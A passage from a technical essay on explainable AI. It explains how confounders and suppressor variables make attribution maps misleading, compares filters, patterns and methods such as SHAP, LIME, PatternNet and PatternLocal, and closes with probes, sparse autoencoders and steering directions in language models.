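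The simulations were a favourable test because the analysis included the responsible regions. Data from real patients may not include the responsible tissue. If that tissue tends to be damaged together with x₁, the filter will give x₁ a weight that reflects damage to the missing tissue. This is why Weichwald and colleagues do not allow causal conclusions from the filter, even in the response-based case. Mauri and colleagues restrict their method to targets that affect the scan, and warn that in the opposite case their generative map might not show a causal relationship.

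### Alzheimer's disease and age

A disease affects the scan, but nobody assigns diseases at random, so a confounder may affect both the disease and the scan. Mauri and colleagues demonstrated the consequences with a public collection of scans from 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 336 healthy controls. The patients were 77 years old on average and the controls 44. Age is a confounder here because it changes the brain and raises the risk of the disease.

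The inputs were estimates of the amount of grey matter in each voxel. Mauri and colleagues first included age as a known variable g with a pattern of its own, b:

x = m + a·y + b·g + noise

This model classified 88.1% of people correctly. Its disease map *a* highlighted shrinkage of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and known to decline early in Alzheimer's disease. Refitting the model without age gave an accuracy of 87.4%, but the map now strongly reflected ageing.

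The difference in accuracy amounts to about three of the 436 people. (Calling everyone healthy would have been right for 77%.) The change in the map is much larger, and we can calculate it. If we regress each voxel on the diagnosis alone, the estimated disease pattern becomes

a + 33·b

because the groups differ by 33 years on average. Suppose a voxel loses 0.3% of its grey matter with each year of age and the disease has no effect on it. The map without age would show a loss of about 10% there and attribute it to Alzheimer's disease.

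Leaving age out does little harm to the predictions because the patients in this collection are older, so someone whose brain looks old is more likely to be a patient. The model that includes age subtracts the signs of ageing and predicts from what remains. As Mauri and colleagues describe it, this model also uses the same prior probability of disease at every age, so the patients' greater age cannot improve its predictions in any other way. The two models therefore reach nearly the same accuracy using partly different evidence.

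We can't use accuracy to determine which map is right, because accuracy depends only on how the inputs and the target occur together. A 10% loss in a voxel may come from the disease or from 33 extra years of age, and if nobody recorded age, both explanations can fit the scans and diagnoses equally well. But they predict different effects from a drug that prevents the disease. Weichwald and Peters call such models observationally but not interventionally equivalent. More data of the same kind would not show which one is right.

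Data from patients and controls of the same age could expose a model that relies on signs of ageing. Those signs would no longer indicate the disease, so the model should do worse. Weichwald and Peters propose robustness as a guide, since a causal model should keep working in new settings that leave its mechanism intact. Passing this test doesn't prove that a model is causal, because the new setting may contain the same confounder. Failing it doesn't rule out a causal model either, because p(y|x) can change even when p(x|y) is correct and stable, as in the example of the specialist clinic.

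Selection can cause the same problem as a confounder. Castro and colleagues point out that doctors biopsy only lesions that already look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels doesn't represent skin lesions in general. Mauri and colleagues note that UK Biobank participants also differ from the general population, and that generative maps made from their data will reflect this. They expect very few confounders beyond age, gender and perhaps the imaging site, because a confounder must affect both the condition and the image. That is reassuring for brain scans, but it is a judgement that can't be checked from the scans alone.

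### Predicting from a person's background

Social data have many more candidates for such variables. In *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, Hardt and Kim (2022) ask whether a model predicts someone's future from what that person does (forward prediction) or from earlier circumstances, such as the parents' education (backward prediction). These terms are unrelated to the forward and backward models of brain imaging. Two models of loan default may be equally accurate even though one relies on how applicants handle money and the other on demographic differences in past repayment.

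Let W be the background variables and h(x) the model's prediction. A model is a pure backward predictor if h(x) and the outcome y are independent given W, and a pure forward predictor if h(x) is independent of W. Most models fall in between. Deleting W from the inputs doesn't guarantee that h(x) is independent of W, because a model can usually infer W from the remaining inputs.

Hardt and Kim instead compare the model with a baseline that predicts the outcome from W alone. In a survey of 28,512 Americans, they predicted who would use health care more than three times in a year, counting visits and nights in hospital. A baseline that used only demographic variables predicted nearly as well as models that used all the survey's information. They also examined COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The number of prior convictions appeared to account for all of its predictive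 power.

A second baseline predicts the model's output from W, which an auditor can do without knowing any outcomes. Suppose the model predicts probabilities and is well calibrated within each background group. Then

average of (h(x) − g(W))² = error of the baseline − error of the model

where g(W) is the model's average prediction for people with background W, and both errors are mean squared errors. If the left side is 0.01, predictions for people with the same background typically differ from their average by only about 0.1, and the individual information reduces the error by 0.01.

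As with the Alzheimer's maps, the full model's accuracy alone would not show this. A reader might think the health-care model identifies people whose behaviour leads to illness, when demographic data alone could provide most of its accuracy. Hardt and Kim point out that shuffling a pure backward predictor's outputs among people with the same background would not increase its expected error. The predictor therefore offers no advantage in choosing which of them to help. They cite a study of an early warning system in Wisconsin's public schools, which predicted accurately but relied mostly on features of the students' environment.

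A strong baseline doesn't show that individual behaviour has no effect. If background largely determined who smokes, it would predict lung disease almost as well as smoking does, but quitting would still help. Hardt and Kim's baselines make no assumption about causes. The choice of W is also open to dispute, and Hardt and Kim accept that it is not purely technical. Prior convictions, for example, precede the prediction, but they reflect a person's own actions as well as policing.

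### Does association deserve the word "explanation"?

On a strict view, a generative model without causal assumptions explains nothing. Shmueli takes explaining to mean testing causal theories, and calls a regression that only captures associations descriptive. Shmueli also observes that social scientists usually fit models of association to observational data and take the causal direction from theory. Mauri and colleagues do something similar when they assume that age affects the brain and not the reverse. On the strict view, the equation x = a·y + noise is only a description until someone adds a causal direction and a list of confounders.

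Haufe and colleagues claim less for association, treating it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an input to count as important (the statistical association property, discussed in the next section). They agree that association doesn't identify what to change. If a genetic condition affects behaviour, treating the behaviour will not cure the condition, even if the treatment changes a model's output. But they argue that anyone looking for confounders must first be able to tell which inputs are associated with the target.

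The requirement works well for effects of the target. It removes suppressors, which no intervention on the target would change, and it would have kept the hippocampus on the Alzheimer's map. It is less reliable for causes. Suppose y = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + noise, where both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.5. The covariance of x₂ with y is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so x₂ fails the requirement even though it is a cause of y. The faithfulness assumption excludes this exact cancellation as a coincidence, but a researcher with a few hundred patients could easily miss a cause whose association with the target is small but not zero.

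Association is therefore a reasonable first test when the target affects the inputs, provided the map has a label such as "differs between patients and controls" rather than "damaged by the disease". The second label is a stronger claim and needs the causal assumptions that Shmueli insists on.

For the surgeon from the first section, a nonzero entry in the pattern only marks tissue that the movement might depend on. To find out whether it does, the surgeon has to intervene, for example by briefly disrupting that tissue during the operation to see whether the movement fails.

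## Feature attribution and patterns for nonlinear predictors

A neural network has no single filter to read or multiply by the input covariance. Researchers usually explain such models by feature attribution, which scores each input by its importance. Readers tend to take a high score as a sign that the input is related to the target. In the April 2026 revision of *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues formalize this expectation as a requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if every input x_j whose score differs significantly from zero is statistically dependent on the target y.

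The requirement works in one direction only, so a method may give zero to an input that carries information about the target, since a model may predict well from only some of the informative inputs. A method that gave every input zero would also meet the requirement. The requirement considers each input separately, which is a problem when inputs matter only in combination.

### Scores for an input that contains only noise

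Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that popular methods give to a suppressor when the classes are Gaussian and the classifier is optimal. We can apply their derivations to the earlier two-input example, in which x₁ carries the class, x₂ contains only noise, and the optimal classifier computes x₁ + 2x₂. For the case (−0.3, 0.6) the output is 0.9, so the classifier chooses the positive class.

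The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes. For a linear model it equals the weight, so the scores are 1 and 2 for every case. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs. In a linear model, which has only one layer, the simplest version of the rule gives input j the amount w_j·x_j. Haufe and colleagues credit Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues with showing that gradient methods, LRP and its generalisation, deep Taylor decomposition, all reduce to the filter when the model is linear. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the case being explained, then multiplies each input's average by that input's change from the baseline. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, this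 again gives w_j·x_j.

LIME draws random points around the case being explained, records the model's output at each, and fits a linear model to those outputs, with more weight on nearby points. If the original model is linear, LIME recovers that model's weights, up to scale.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. An input's score is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which we could reveal the inputs. The result depends on how we fill in the inputs not yet revealed. SHAP, a popular approximation, draws them as if they were independent of the revealed ones, which for a linear model gives w_j·x_j again. A later variant draws them from their distribution given the revealed inputs. With this variant, revealing x₂ = 0.6 first in the example contributes nothing, because x₁ averages −1.2 when x₂ = 0.6, and −1.2 + 2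 × 0.6 = 0. Revealing x₂ after x₁ raises the expected output from −0.49 to 0.9, a contribution of 1.39. The score for x₂ is the average of the two contributions, 0.69.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | 1 | 2 |
| LRP, integrated gradients, SHAP with independent inputs | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| SHAP with dependent inputs | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual (change needed to reach the boundary) | −0.18 | −0.36 |
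| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Only the pattern has the property. In the second row, x₁, the only input that carries information about the class, counts as evidence against the positive class, and the noise in x₂ counts as the evidence for it. That is correct as a description of the sum −0.3 + 1.2. Looking only at the highest scores wouldn't help, because x₂ has the larger score in every row but the last.

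Wilming and colleagues found a few other methods that give x₂ a score of zero. One of them, the M-plot, shows the model's average output among real cases with a given value of a feature. For x₂ this average is always zero, because the values of x₁ that occur with each x₂ cancel its contribution. A partial dependence plot fixes x₂ but lets x₁ vary as if the two were unrelated, so it shows a line with a slope of 2. Wilming and colleagues attribute the successes to the use of correlations in the data, but the SHAP variant with dependent inputs also uses correlations and still gives x₂ a nonzero score.

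### Permutation importance, derived in full

Permutation importance shuffles one input among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. Suppose the model is ŷ = w·x, with all variables measured from their means, and we measure the squared error. Let e = y − w·x be the error for one case. Shuffling replaces x_j with x_j′, the value from a random other case, so the error becomes

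e + w_j(x_j − x_j′)

We square this, average over the cases and subtract the original average of e². The increase in error is

2w_j · average of e(x_j − x_j′) + w_j² · average of (x_j − x_j′)²

The shuffled value x_j′ has the same variance as x_j and is independent of it, so the last average is 2Var(x_j). It is also independent of e, so the first average reduces to the covariance of e and x_j. The importance of input j is therefore

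2w_j² · Var(x_j) + 2w_j · Cov(e, x_j)

A least-squares model leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input, so only the first term remains:

2w_j² · Var(x_j)

This score is positive for every input that varies and has a nonzero weight, whether or not the input carries information about the target. In the two-input example, with the classes coded as ±1, the least-squares weights are 0.56 and 1.12. The formula gives an importance of 2.06 for x₁ and 0.38 for x₂, compared with a mean squared error of 0.16 before shuffling. Shuffling x₂ raises the classification error rate from 1.0% to 11.9%. This is worse than the 6.9% we would get without x₂, because the classifier now adds noise from another example instead of subtracting the noise in the current one.

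### Why removal tests reward these scores

Real data rarely come with a known list of important inputs, so researchers often judge an attribution method by removing the inputs it scores highly and measuring how much the model's accuracy falls. Pixel flipping overwrites the highest-scoring pixels of an image. Another test, Remove and Retrain, also trains a new model on the altered data. A steep fall counts as evidence that the scores are faithful to the model.

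A suppressor passes this test because removing it makes the classifier less accurate. If we set the weight on x₂ to zero, or retrain without x₂, the error rate rises from 1.0% to 6.9%. If we add a third input that depends weakly on the class, with class means of ±0.2 and independent noise of variance 1, removing it from the best classifier raises the error rate by about 0.02 percentage points, whereas removing x₂ raises it to 6.7%. The test therefore favours a map that ranks the suppressor far above an input that does depend on the class. A pattern map would rank the third input above the suppressor and look less faithful.

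Remove and Retrain measures how much worse the best classifier performs without one input, which the previous section called relevance for decoding. This is a sensible quantity, but it can't test whether scores reflect association because, like the attribution methods, it doesn't distinguish an input's association with the target from its usefulness for prediction.

### Benchmarks with known answers

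Artificial data avoid the problem because their designers know which inputs carry information about the target. Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark of eight-by-eight-pixel images, laid out like the earlier 64-channel simulation. The right half of each image contains no signal, so anything a method highlights there is a false positive. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were nearly perfect.

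The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen pixel that carries class information scores higher than one that doesn't, which is 0.5 for guessing. LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was nearly perfect. SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well. The linear pattern and PatternNet, a version of it for neural networks, came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP scored the lower left corner, which contains only signal, lower than the upper right, which contains only disturbance.

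These scores measure how well a map agrees with the association between features and class, so they penalise a method like LRP, which is meant to describe the classifier. They show how poor a guide its map is to where the class appears, but not that the map misdescribes the classifier.

XAI-TRIS, a harder benchmark, consists of 64-by-64-pixel images with Tetris shapes hidden in noise. In the linear version, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. In the "XOR" version, every image contains both shapes, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. In a third version, the shapes move and rotate. The noise is either independent in each pixel or smoothed across the image. Smoothing makes background pixels share noise with nearby pixels of the shape, so a model can use them as suppressors. *EXACT* (2024),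 which describes a platform for comparing explanation methods, reports that attribution methods highlighted such pixels in XAI-TRIS and scored worse as a result.

Suppressors may not be the only source of misleading scores. Clark, Wilming and colleagues proposed one of the methods described below in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (2025). Clark and colleagues have since tested attribution methods on photographs of cats and dogs, some with watermarks. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark; in another, half of each did; in a third, none did. The attribution methods gave watermarks in the test images significant importance with all three training sets. Clark and colleagues attribute this to visual salience. The network itself might also respond to a conspicuous mark it has never seen, in which case the scores would accurately describe the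 model but not the data.

### PatternNet

Kindermans and colleagues proposed PatternNet in 2017 to extend the linear pattern to neural networks. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, so each has its own filter. PatternNet runs the training data through the network and computes a pattern for every neuron from the covariance of its inputs with its weighted sum. To explain a prediction, it works back from the output as in a gradient calculation, but uses each neuron's pattern in place of its weights. A companion method, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by the corresponding pattern entry, which gives (1 × 1, 2 × 0) = (1, 0) for the two-input example.

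In a network with one layer, PatternNet is the same as the linear pattern, which explains its near-perfect scores on linear data. With more layers, the neurons' patterns don't always combine correctly. Suppose one hidden neuron copies x₁, another copies x₂, and the output neuron adds them with weights of 1 and 2. This network computes x₁ + 2x₂, like the original classifier. The output neuron's pattern is (1, 0), so the map depends only on the first hidden neuron's pattern, which is the one we found earlier for a predictor that uses x₁ alone. The map is therefore about (1, −0.09) after scaling, instead of (1, 0).

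The suppressor again has a nonzero score, which is small and negative, although the network computes the same function as before. The earlier formula for several outputs at once would correct the error here, but PatternNet treats the neurons separately.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* notes that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have shown weaknesses on XAI-TRIS. Wilming and colleagues observed that, even on the linear benchmark, the maps for single images barely resembled those images. The maps closely matched the average map, so they seemed to depend more on statistics of the training data than on the individual image.

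### PatternGAM

A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve. For a yes-or-no target, the log odds are

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

with extra terms for pairs of inputs if needed. Many researchers consider these models interpretable because they can plot each curve. But a suppressor needs a curve that isn't flat, for the same reason that it needs a nonzero weight in a linear model. A reader of the plot could then conclude that the risk rises or falls with an input that has nothing to do with it.

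PatternGAM, the method of Clark and colleagues, treats each f_j(x_j) as a new input to a linear model in which every weight is 1. It then computes the pattern entry

a_j = Cov(f_j(x_j), total) / Var(total)

where the total is the model's log odds. In the two-input example the curves are straight lines, f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 2x₂, and the covariance of 2x₂ with the total is zero. Since curves can have very different scales, these entries are hard to compare. PatternGAM therefore also fits a logistic regression with one curve as its only input, and replaces f_j with

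b_j·f_j + d_j

where b_j and d_j are the fitted slope and constant. A suppressor gets a slope near zero, so its plotted curve becomes flat.

Clark and colleagues applied this to MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, to explain predictions of death. They found inputs that predict death on their own but that the full model hardly uses, and suppressors, which the model uses although they are uninformative. Other inputs were somewhat informative, but the model used them in the opposite direction, so an ordinary plot would have given a doctor the wrong sign.

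On XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular attribution methods and over the usual reading of the curves. Their accuracy measure does not penalise missed inputs. That fits the statistical association property, but the measure therefore can't show how many informative inputs the method overlooks. PatternGAM can overlook some inputs because its formula can stretch or flip a model's curve but not change its shape. If the model's curve for an input is a straight line while the risk is high at both ends of the input's range, the fitted slope could be near zero.

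Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, urge restraint in calling these models interpretable because their curves are often not unique. For instance, moving part of f₁(x₁) into a term for the pair x₁ and x₂ would change the pattern entry for f₁ without changing any prediction.

### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, the method of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, works with any predictor. It explains one case at a time:

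1. It simplifies the inputs if necessary, for example by grouping pixels into patches.
2. It fits a linear model to the predictor's outputs around the case, as LIME does. This gives local weights w.
3. It applies these weights to real training samples, each weighted by its closeness to the case, to get local predictions ỹ = w·x.
4. It computes the pattern from the weighted samples, as the covariance of each input with ỹ divided by the variance of ỹ plus a penalty λ.

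Step 3 uses the local predictions instead of the true labels, because a pattern computed from the labels would explain the task rather than the model.

The paper's example has three independent hidden variables, s₁, s₂ and d, and three inputs:

x = (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d), with y = sign(s₁·s₂)

The target is positive when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best predictor uses x₃ to remove d from the other inputs, and takes the sign of

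(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁·s₂

Suppose s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 0.5, so x = (2.5, 0.5, 0.5). Differentiating the product gives the local weights

w = (x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃) = (1, 2, 1)

The suppressor x₃ gets as much weight as x₁. But the local prediction for another sample is

1·(s₁ + d) + 2·(s₂ − d) + 1·d = s₁ + 2s₂

so d cancels. The covariance of x₃ with this prediction is zero, and the pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0). The cancellation happens at every point, because the local weights always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, LIME, SHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal's average score for it was almost zero.

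However, this derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset. The result changes if the covariances come from a small neighbourhood, as they are meant to in this method. Suppose all three hidden variables are Gaussian with variance 1, and the proximity weights follow a Gaussian curve with a given width.

| Width of the neighbourhood | Pattern, scaled so that x₂ has 2 |
|---|---|
| unlimited | (1, 2, 0) |
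| 2 | (1.19, 2, 0.16) |
| 1 | (1.27, 2, 0.36) |
| 0.5 | (1.19, 2, 0.65) |
| 0.1 | (1.01, 2, 0.98) |

As the neighbourhood around the case shrinks, the pattern approaches the filter. In a tiny neighbourhood, all inputs are limited to the same narrow range, so they hardly vary together. Their covariance matrix is then nearly a multiple of the identity, and multiplying the filter by it barely changes the filter's direction. More data would not help, because this is not a sampling error.

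Small neighbourhoods also increase the sampling error. With 64 independent inputs of variance 1 and a width of 1, an average over 40,000 samples weighted by their closeness to the mean is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 4 samples. A width of 2 raises the equivalent sample size to about 11,000, but each input then keeps 80% of its original variance, so the neighbourhood is hardly local. In the version used for the main results, the penalty λ doesn't stabilise the map, because it divides every entry by the same number and the researchers rescale the maps afterwards. Grouping pixels into patches helps, but makes the map coarser.

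On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat all other methods on the XOR images and the images with moving shapes when the noise was independent. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but was no better than two edge-detection filters that don't use the model, and was sometimes worse. A further test supports the idea that PatternLocal's advantage comes from handling suppressors. As the researchers replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in small XOR images, the other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable.

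These results may overstate how well PatternLocal would do in practice. The researchers chose the width and other settings by comparing maps with the correct answer on validation images. They did this for every method that had settings, but PatternLocal had more settings than most. Nobody can tune the width this way on real data, where the correct map is unknown.

They also used brain scans of healthy people with three to five artificial lesions added to each scan. A network had to tell round lesions from irregular ones. The table shows how far a map's importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and how much of the importance lay outside the lesions. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

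| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside lesions, all scores | Distance, top scores | Outside lesions, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME. With only the top scores, it had the smallest distance, but integrated gradients placed a larger share of its importance inside the lesions, although that share varied widely from scan to scan. The improvement over LIME is the most convincing result, because PatternLocal starts from the same kind of local fit. The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods doesn't hold for these scans. The conference version adds recordings of people imagining movements and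 describes the resulting maps as physiologically plausible, but there is no known answer to check those maps against.

### Does a suppressor belong in the explanation?

A serious objection to the whole programme is that a suppressor changes the model's output, so an account of the model that leaves it out is false. In the two-input example, lowering x₂ from 0.6 to 0.1 reverses the decision, but an engineer who trusted the pattern (1, 0) would see no reason to check the sensor that measures x₂. Nor could anyone have predicted the failure at the second hospital in the earlier example from the pattern, because only the filter showed that the model depended on the shared noise. A least-squares model's pattern is also just the covariance of each input with the target, so it is hard to see why it should count as an explanation of the model.

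No attribution method can satisfy both sensitivity and the statistical association property in this example, because the two logically conflict. Sensitivity, a requirement that comes with integrated gradients, means that if two inputs differ in one variable and lead to different predictions, that variable must get a nonzero score. Changing only x₂ changes the prediction, so x₂ must get a nonzero score to satisfy sensitivity, but the statistical association property requires its score to be zero. Haufe and colleagues accept sensitivity as a meaningful check but deny that satisfying it makes an explanation correct or useful.

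They also question what it means for a model to "use" an input. In their simplest example, x₁ = y − x₂, and the model adds the two inputs to get exactly y. When x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes with it, so the output stays the same. Only editing the recorded value of x₂ or measuring it wrongly would change the output. Similarly, when a heartbeat reaches two recording channels, the output doesn't change if the patient's heart beats harder, but anyone worried about a loose electrode still needs to see the weight on its channel.

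Haufe and colleagues reply mainly with the argument from the first section that checking a model, making discoveries and choosing interventions all require facts about the data. A highlighted suppressor can mislead people in each case. The paper that introduced LIME describes a doctor who decides whether to trust a diagnosis of flu after seeing that it rests on sneezing and headache. If LIME also highlights a suppressor, the doctor may reject a sound model or conclude that the suppressor is a sign of flu. In scientific discovery, a highlighted suppressor suggests a false hypothesis. In an intervention, changing a suppressor can alter the prediction without altering the target.

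The argument is strongest for discovery and intervention, where people act on the world and the model is only a means. Clark and colleagues give an example from *cc-Shapley*, the paper that defines suppressors by causal structure. Ordinary Shapley values suggested that a high body-mass index lowers the risk of diabetes, but the sign reversed once the calculation accounted for causal relations between the inputs. The argument is weaker for diagnosing faults, because judging whether a model relies on sensible evidence requires the data, but predicting when it will fail, as at the second hospital, also requires its weights. The objection and the reply are therefore each right for the purposes they address.

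The property itself also has a weakness when the goal is discovery. In PatternLocal's example, x₁ and x₂ are each independent of y, because s₁ alone gives no information about whether the signs of s₁ and s₂ match. Read strictly, the property would therefore forbid a nonzero score for any of the three inputs. It would also forbid one for the shapes in the XOR images, even though the benchmark counts them as important. Two genes that cause a disease only in combination could fail the property in the same way, although Haufe and colleagues say explanations should uncover such interactions.

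Testing each input together with the others would detect these genes, but it would also detect suppressors, which are likewise independent of the target on their own and informative when combined with other inputs. Telling such genes from suppressors takes knowledge of how the data arose. As in the previous section, an exact cancellation is unlikely in nature, but a small study could miss the weak association that remains.

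## Reading and changing a concept inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes activations for each token. Each layer reads the activations and adds its results to them, and the model predicts the next token from the final activations. Here the inputs x are the activations at one layer, and the target y is a concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a review is positive. Activations are much easier to change than brain activity. A researcher can add a vector to them, let the remaining layers run and see what the model writes. This directly tests whether a direction that can be used to read a concept can also be used to change it.

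### Probes and mean differences

As in the earlier study of pleased and annoyed messages, a linear probe's weights are a filter, and the pattern is, up to scale, the mean difference. This is the average of the activations of texts with the concept (μ₊) minus the average for texts without it (μ₋). For a target of +1 or −1,

a = (μ₊ − μ₋) / 2

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two directions for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Multiplying the probes' weights by the covariance of the activations gave patterns with a median cosine of 0.99 with the mean differences. This is expected because the researchers used the probes' training data, where any predictor that fits closely has nearly this pattern. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only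 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen, which means a median angle of more than 70 degrees in both models.

### When a readout ignores a concept

Suppose a later part of the network computes a linear readout, r·x + b. If the concept changes by δ and everything else stays the same, the activations move by δ·a, and the readout changes by

r·(δ·a) = δ·(r·a)

The readout is unaffected by the concept only if r·a = 0, meaning r is orthogonal to the pattern. The probe's weights do not appear in this condition.

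In the example with two Gaussian classes, the pattern is (1.5, 0) and the best filter is (1, 2). The readout 2x₁ − x₂ is orthogonal to the filter, but its class means are 3 and −3 and its noise variance is 5.43, so it would classify about 90% of cases correctly. The readout x₂ carries no information about the class, even though it is not orthogonal to the filter.

This matters to anyone who wants a network to stop relying on a concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, recommend the mean difference for this purpose, provided that other factors are controlled. They place the filter and the pattern in one family of directions by maximising

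(squared correlation with the concept) × (variance)^γ

over directions of length 1. At γ = 0 this gives the filter, at γ = 1 the mean difference, and for very large γ the first principal component. In the two-input example, the filter's direction has a squared correlation of 0.84 with the class but a variance of only 0.53. For the pattern's direction, the figures are 0.69 and 3.27, so the product is five times as large.

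Fel and colleagues tested the family on an image network, using bird photographs whose backgrounds perfectly predicted the type of bird during training. They penalised the classifier for responding to the background direction. With the filter, accuracy on the worst group was only about 61% to 63%. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased and levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2. One of their two classifiers did about 1.5 points better at γ = 1.5 than with the mean difference, so the mean difference is not the only good choice.

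The same condition affects measurements of how much a network depends on a concept. Researchers who study image networks often use a probe's weights as a "concept activation vector" and measure how fast the output changes along it. Suppose the readout is (1, −1) and the concept moves the activations along (1, 1), so the true sensitivity is zero. If correlated noise tilts the probe's weights to (2, 1), the measured sensitivity is 1. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this problem in a similar two-dimensional example and proposes replacing the weights with the pattern.

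The researchers measured the true direction of a concept to check which vector was closer to it. They altered images, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the patterns were closer to the true direction, while the probes' weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

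Pahde and colleagues then retrained networks to ignore the timestamp. Before retraining, an attribution method assigned 62% of the importance to the timestamp in that same network. Penalising the probes' directions reduced this share to between 54% and 60%, and penalising the pattern reduced it to 26%. In two other networks, even penalising the pattern lowered the share by only two or three percentage points, and in one of them it also reduced accuracy on images without the timestamp from 84% to 76%. Pahde and colleagues still recommend probe weights for applications that only need to detect whether a concept is present.

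### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and mean differences both require labelled texts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of latent factors, usually called features, from the activations alone. Its encoder computes the strength of each feature,

s_k = σ(e_k·x + c_k)

where c_k is a constant and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations:

x ≈ d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + d_K s_K + constant

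Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping most features at zero for any given token.

The decoder's equation is the latent-factor model from the first section, so each d_k is a pattern. For given feature strengths, regressing the activations on the features gives the decoder with the smallest squared error, and the general formula for several outputs computes patterns by the same regression. The encoder vector e_k reads a feature from the activations, so it is a filter. In the heartbeat example, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, an autoencoder that found the two factors could read s with the filter (1, −1) and write it with the pattern (1, 0).

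Fel and colleagues note that a feature's encoder and decoder vectors coincide only if the directions of different features are orthogonal. In practice, the encoder vector, unlike the decoder vector, bends away from features that often occur with its own. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify its direction.

A decoder vector is the pattern of a feature, and the feature may not match the concept a researcher has in mind. Researchers usually label features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them, often with the help of another language model. If the label is wrong, they will steer with the wrong pattern.

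### Which direction steers best?

Steering replaces x with x + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. If the rest of the network were a single linear readout r, a push of length 1 along v would change its output by r·v. The strongest such push would be along r itself, but we can't determine r from the probe or the mean difference. If r were the best filter, (1, 2), a push along it would change the output more than twice as much as an equally long push along the pattern.

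The argument for the pattern is that it reproduces the change that normally accompanies the concept, and later layers must respond to that change if they use the concept. In the two-input example, we can raise the best classifier's score from the negative class's average to the positive class's average by adding either (3, 0) along the pattern, which is the actual difference between the classes, or (0.6, 1.2) along the filter. The filter moves x₁ by only a fifth of the class difference and x₂ by about three standard deviations, although x₂ has nothing to do with the class. Later layers that use only x₁ would respond weakly, and others might respond to the unusual value of x₂. Which argument is stronger depends on how real networks use their activations.

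Marks and Tegmark (2023) provided early evidence from LLaMA-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and used them to alter the model's judgement of a different kind of statement, about the meanings of Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference scored 0.77 and the weights of a logistic probe scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, and the logistic probe did better at making true statements look false.

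Marks and Tegmark also knew that the mean difference is not the best detector, so they multiplied it by the inverse covariance when classifying new statements of the same kind as the training data. The result is the filter used in linear discriminant analysis.

Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from the vectors' different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it raised its own probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. The length of the probe's vector therefore equals the length of the mean difference multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.3, the probe's vector would be less than a third as long as the mean difference.

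*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by choosing the best strength for each method and concept. The study tested 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 models, with 144 training texts per concept. Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and expressing the concept. The steering score combines these ratings, and a low rating on any one lowers it sharply. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

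| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| One vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

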